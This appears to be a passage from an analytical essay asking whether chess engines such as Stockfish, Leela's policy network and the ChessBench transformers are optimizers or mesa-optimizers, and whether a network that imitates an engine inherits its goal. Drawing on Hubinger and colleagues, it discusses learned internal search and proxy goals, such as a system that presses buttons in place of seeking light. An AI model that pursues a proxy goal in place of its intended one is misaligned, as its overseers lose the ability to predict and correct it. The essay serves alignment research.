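A further distinction comes from Bayesian statistics. Let J(z, x) measure how bad a solution *z* is for a problem *x*. Direct optimization finds the best solution to each new problem separately:

z*(x) = argmin over *z* of J(z, x).

Amortized optimization starts with a collection of solved problems. It trains a function *f* with weights φ to go straight from a problem to its solution:

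φ* = argmin over φ of E[ L(z*, f_φ(x)) ].

Here L measures the error in one answer, and E is the average over the solved problems. Given a new problem x, the system outputs f_φ*(x). The second minimisation is over weights instead of solutions, and it finishes before the new problem arrives.

AlphaZero uses both direct and amortized optimization. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* showed that AlphaZero's search, the direct part, approximately solves a separate problem for each position, with a penalty, weighted by λ, for departing from the old policy. Training, the amortized part, then fits one set of weights to the search results for many positions.

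*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) points out that the exact solution to the search's problem gives every move the same selection score. In the earlier example with a capture, a quiet move and a knight sacrifice, all three moves score 0.96 at the solution for 40 simulations, so the scores don't favor any of them for the next visit. The search approaches equal scores by trying moves, while the trained network estimates the result in one pass.

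"Amortized" means that the initial computation is spread over many later uses. Stockfish needed 8,864 days of computation to label ChessBench. It takes about 1.5 seconds to choose a move in the same way, so a network trained on the labels would have to choose about 510 million moves to save as much computation as the labeling used, not counting the computation needed to train and run the network.

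### Four chess players compared

The table below applies these definitions to four players. The last is a look-up table of Stockfish's preferred moves, such as the best-move labels in ChessBench.

| Definition | Stockfish | Leela with search | Leela's policy network alone | Look-up table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search against a represented objective | Yes | Yes | Not shown | No |
| Selection | Yes | Yes | Not shown | No |
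| Control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the positions it contains |
| Optimizing system (with the board and a weaker opponent) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if almost complete |
| Direct or amortized | Direct, with a learned evaluation | Both | Amortized, possibly with direct parts | Stored answers only |

Even Stockfish is not a purely direct optimizer. Ruoss and colleagues note that it evaluates positions with a small network trained on the evaluations of an earlier version of Stockfish that used human chess heuristics.

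The look-up table is the clearest case where structure and behaviour give different answers about whether a system is an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues say that a model that stores a separate answer for every input can never be a mesa-optimizer. But a complete table of Stockfish's moves would steer games as well as Stockfish does. A table built from ChessBench would soon have no move to give, because only 14.7% of the positions in a sample of new games also occur in ChessBench, and most of those are from the opening.

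For the policy network, the first verdict depends on what counts as a search. The policy head scores every legal move, and the program plays the one with the highest score. An image classifier also scores every category, and Hubinger and colleagues say that such networks generally do not optimize. An optimizer's score has to measure how well an option serves the objective, but the policy head's score estimates what share of the search's visits a move would get. Something more like a search might happen in earlier layers, where Cruz found traces of two lines at once, but no systematic experiment has shown that the network compares lines by their value.

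The conclusion about selection is the same, for the same reason. Control is easier to judge because the network has one attempt at each game and its moves determine which positions it faces later.

Under Flint's definition, the system to judge is the whole game. A single pass through Leela is similar to a feed-forward network that identifies faces, which Flint gives as an example of an AI system that is not an optimizing system. In a game, however, the network acts again after every reply. If the opponent makes a strange move, or someone shifts a pawn, the network continues from the new position and will usually still beat a weaker player. Against a much stronger engine, the game tends towards the network's defeat, so whether the game counts as a system that optimizes for the network's win depends on the opponent as well as on the network.

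Flint's test gives a different result inside the forward pass. When Jenner and colleagues overwrote the vector on the 3rd move's target square, the later layers often did not repair the damage. A tree search can partly recover. If someone changes the sacrifice's average value from 0.9 to 0.5 after 15 visits, another 15 visits that return 0.9 will raise it to 0.7. The search will eventually make those visits because the bonus for neglected moves keeps growing.

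The policy network is amortized because of how it was trained. This does not settle whether the function it learned includes some direct optimization.

The ChessBench transformers show how much a small design choice can affect whether a system counts as an optimizer. The best-move network raises the same doubts as Leela's policy head. The action-value network, by contrast, is paired with a program that compares its predictions. Together they search about 30 options against a represented objective, so they satisfy Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer. But the programmers wrote that search, so the network is not a mesa-optimizer.

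### Arguments for and against

A policy network may still optimize during play after being optimized in training, just as humans make plans even though evolution optimized them before they were born. The argument that the network is not an optimizer because all the optimizing happened during training holds only if training left nothing to work out during play, as with a look-up table.

A stronger argument is that nobody has found an objective that the policy network uses to compare moves. In his post on the Leela study, Jenner wrote that he had not expected to find an explicit, compact objective. Leela's search, if it has one, would probably be specific to chess and full of heuristics, and it might not represent the goal of winning anywhere. He said that his results could not show whether Leela is "trying" to win or pursuing something that usually goes along with winning.

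The network represents winning in one sense, since its value head predicts the game's result from the same final vectors that the policy head uses. But we lack evidence that it applies these predictions to future positions when it chooses a move. In the forgotten puzzles of Sandmann and colleagues, the policy head often rejected a move that led to a position the value head rated highly. This is evidence that the network does not consistently compare moves by value, although it may still do so in easier positions.

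On the other hand, the network reliably steers games towards wins, against a wide range of opponents and from positions it has never seen. This counts as control and meets Flint's definition of optimization, but it is not enough to meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because a complete look-up table could do the same without searching.

The causal evidence that future moves influence the present one distinguishes Leela from a look-up table, but it doesn't show that Leela searches, which would also require comparing lines. How much this matters depends on why one cares about search. Hubinger and colleagues focus on search because they expect systems that use it to pursue coherent objectives, but they concede that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient for that. Looking ahead along a single line might be enough to make a system pursue a distant result.

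### A direct optimizer inside a feed-forward network

Training a network to imitate solutions could produce a direct optimizer inside it, if solving the problem is the best way to predict the solution. The usual objection is that direct optimization needs many rounds of trial and evaluation, while a feed-forward network has a fixed number of layers, no loops and no obvious way to branch.

Critics of this objection reply that nobody knows what a direct optimizer requires. Feed-forward networks can carry out many kinds of computation, and a wide layer can process many candidates at once. The small path-finding transformers described earlier do a lot of search-like work in a few layers. Leela's 15 layers therefore rule out a long search but not a short one.

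A network may also compute the best answer without trying any candidates. Gauss–Jordan elimination, a standard method for solving linear equations, computes the solution directly. The column rule for the Nim-like game described earlier, applied to the remainders after division by 4, also gives a winning move directly. Both methods solve the specific case they are given, but they are not selection because neither compares candidates. If Leela has learned similar rules for parts of chess, a list of the lines it considers would leave out some of its best calculation.

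Hubinger and colleagues expect learned optimizers to be more likely in networks with memory, because a network that can store intermediate results has more time to compute. They also conjecture that the shallowest or smallest circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer. Both ideas suggest that internal search is more likely in the recurrent Sokoban networks than in Leela, which fits the evidence so far.

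### What a hand-written search suggests

Hubinger and colleagues expect that for most tasks, training will do nearly all the optimizing and produce a network of finely tuned heuristics. But they noted in 2019 that this approach had not scaled to chess, Go and shogi, where the best programs paired a learned network with a hand-written tree search. They inferred that a network able to play chess well by itself would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search, which would make it a mesa-optimizer.

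They give a simple model of the reason. Measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining options, so choosing one move out of 32 takes five bits. Training has P bits to spend on an environment with N different situations, each of which needs its own policy. Building a network that can do *x* bits of optimizing for itself costs f(x) bits, and training divides the rest among the situations. The best *x* is

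x* = argmax over *x* of [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ].

Setting the derivative to zero gives f′(x*) = N. Adding to the network's own search is therefore worthwhile as long as one more bit takes fewer than N bits from training. N is huge in a varied environment, so search has the advantage in this model.

Two of the model's simplifications matter in chess. It assigns a separate policy to each position, but a knight fork works in much the same way in millions of positions, so the effective N is far smaller than the number of positions. It also leaves out the limit that the number of layers places on *x*. Hubinger and colleagues point out that gradual training can find a search only if a half-built one improves the results. Following a single line of moves might be a useful halfway stage.

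Their inference has only partly held up. Searchless networks now play strong chess and show signs of look-ahead, but nobody has shown that they run a tree search. Either they search in ways the experiments missed, or heuristics and limited look-ahead produce stronger play than Hubinger and colleagues expected. The strongest engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela with search.

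Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that a hand-written search may reduce the benefit of learning another search inside the network, because the program already does the optimizing. This is true of Leela's playing strength, since the search corrects most of the policy head's mistakes. It is less true of the training loss, which penalises the policy head for every difference from the search's result, even those the search would have corrected.

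### A matter of degree

Flint regards optimization as a matter of degree. A ball rolling into a valley withstands a few kinds of disturbance, and a robot that pushes the ball there withstands many more. By this standard, Leela with search optimizes more strongly than its policy network alone, because it wins from more positions and against better opponents.

In AlphaZero's search, the penalty weight λ sets the balance between following the old policy and optimizing. This weight shrinks as the search runs more simulations, so a long search depends less on the old policy than a short one.

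Nobody has a comparable number for what happens inside the policy network. One could estimate it by changing only the value of a line's final position and measuring how much the probability of the first move changes. The network might respond strongly in short forcing lines and hardly at all in quiet positions, and a single verdict for the whole network would then be misleading.

Some practical questions can be answered without deciding whether amortized search counts as optimization. A commenter on Jenner's post argued that if researchers could read the future actions behind an AI system's present choice, they could detect dangerous plans whether or not the system represents its objective explicitly. Jenner agreed that explicit objectives might matter less than he had suggested. But he doubted that the method would transfer easily beyond chess, where states and moves are clearly defined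 and researchers can use stronger engines to learn why a move is right.

### Behaviour in new situations

The distinction between direct and amortized optimization matters more for predicting what a system will do in unfamiliar situations. Given enough time and a sound evaluation, a direct optimizer can find a move unlike anything played before, while an amortized one depends on how well its training carries over. Stockfish would play perfectly with unlimited time, but a ChessBench network with unlimited capacity would at best exactly copy Stockfish limited to 50 milliseconds per move, including its mistakes.

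Some AI safety researchers infer that amortized systems should be more predictable, because their behaviour stays close to their training data. Critics respond that extra computation can also produce better training data. In AlphaZero, for example, each improvement in the network improves the next search, so the limit on the network's performance is fixed only once training ends. Critics also argue that staying close to the training data is reassuring only if the network generalizes as expected, which the failures on strange boards give reason to doubt.

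### Changing the goal

Leela's search can take on a new goal without retraining. Its value head used to predict only the expected score, but since 2019 it has predicted separate chances of a win, a draw and a loss, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023). Leela Chess Zero's *LeelaChessZero/lc0 v0.30.0-rc2* describes a setting that determines how much a draw is worth to White. A value of 0 gives normal scoring, and −1 makes a draw as bad as a loss, as in "Armageddon" games, where a draw counts as a win for Black.

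Suppose White has to choose between a solid move and a sharp one, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1.

| Move | Win | Draw | Loss | Value with normal scoring | Value with Armageddon scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | 30% | 65% | 5% | 0.25 | −0.40 |
| Sharp | 45% | 25% | 30% | 0.15 | −0.10 |

With the same network weights, the search selects the solid move under normal scoring and the sharp one under Armageddon scoring. Another setting, contempt, adjusts the predictions for the opponent's strength. Sadler's *setting up wdl contempt for leela in nibbler* describes using it to look for openings that maximise the winning chances against someone rated 400 points lower.

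These settings change how the engine uses the value head's predictions, so the policy head's probabilities stay the same and keep directing the search towards moves that suited the old goal. The new goal also has to be something the value head can already predict. For example, the settings could not make Leela try to lose all its pieces.

The ChessBench networks differ in the same way. With the action-value network, the program would play to lose if it picked the move with the lowest predicted winning chance instead of the highest. Picking the best-move network's least probable move would be a less effective way to lose. That move would usually be bad, but the network's training did little to teach it to distinguish bad moves from terrible ones.

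Retraining is therefore the only known way to give the policy network a completely new goal. Sandmann and colleagues' steering experiments changed how much weight it gave to the opponent's threats, which is a change of style. We can learn from this how the network stores its preferences, but not whether it optimizes. In Flint's examples, no tiny change could give a ball in a valley a different target, and a tree would need the same genetic change in all its cells to grow differently shaped leaves. The policy network resembles the tree because its preferences seem to be spread over many weights.

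### Whether a student inherits its teacher's goal

A network that imitates Stockfish might learn to aim for wins, or it might learn only the kinds of moves Stockfish tends to play. The ChessBench transformer's labels did not favour quick mates over slow ones. Its failure to finish won games therefore reflects what the labels left out, and is not evidence that it learned only Stockfish's typical moves.

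The underlying difficulty is that different goals can produce the same behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system that is rewarded when a lamp is on and can turn it on only by pressing a button. The system would act identically whether its goal was to have light or to press buttons. In most chess positions, a player who aims to win, one who aims to keep material and a safe king, and one who copies a search would also choose similar moves.

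Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to expect such substitutes. Humans care about food and avoiding pain, not directly about spreading their genes, because working out how each meal affects reproduction would take far too much thought. A network with 15 layers has a similar problem, since it can count material with little computation but often cannot work out who will win. The overridden solutions fit this account, because the network gave up a winning sacrifice for apparent safety.

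Imitating an optimizer might also pass on its goal. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting human behaviour may require a process similar to human judgement, including something like motives. Likewise, the most compact way to predict an optimizer's choices may be to optimize for the same thing. But Leela's training was long enough for it to learn a very large number of heuristics, which could make its play look directed at winning without any such process.

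To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need a teacher whose goal and habits can recommend different moves. Leela's draw setting could provide one:

1. Train one student on searches in which a draw counts as a loss for White, and a second student on ordinary searches.
2. Remove from both students' policy targets the positions where White has to choose whether to allow a perpetual check, an endless series of checks that leads to a draw.
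3. Keep perpetual checks in the training data for the value heads, so that both students can recognise them as draws.
4. Test the students as White in positions where the natural attacking move allows a perpetual check and a quieter move keeps winning chances.

The first student's teacher would usually have attacked, because attacking normally makes a draw less likely. If the student learned only to attack, it should play the attacking move at least as often as the second student does. If it learned to avoid draws, it should play the quieter move more often than the second student, even though its policy head was never trained on an example of that choice. The two students' value heads would have to recognise the draws equally well, or a difference in play might reflect knowledge rather than goals.
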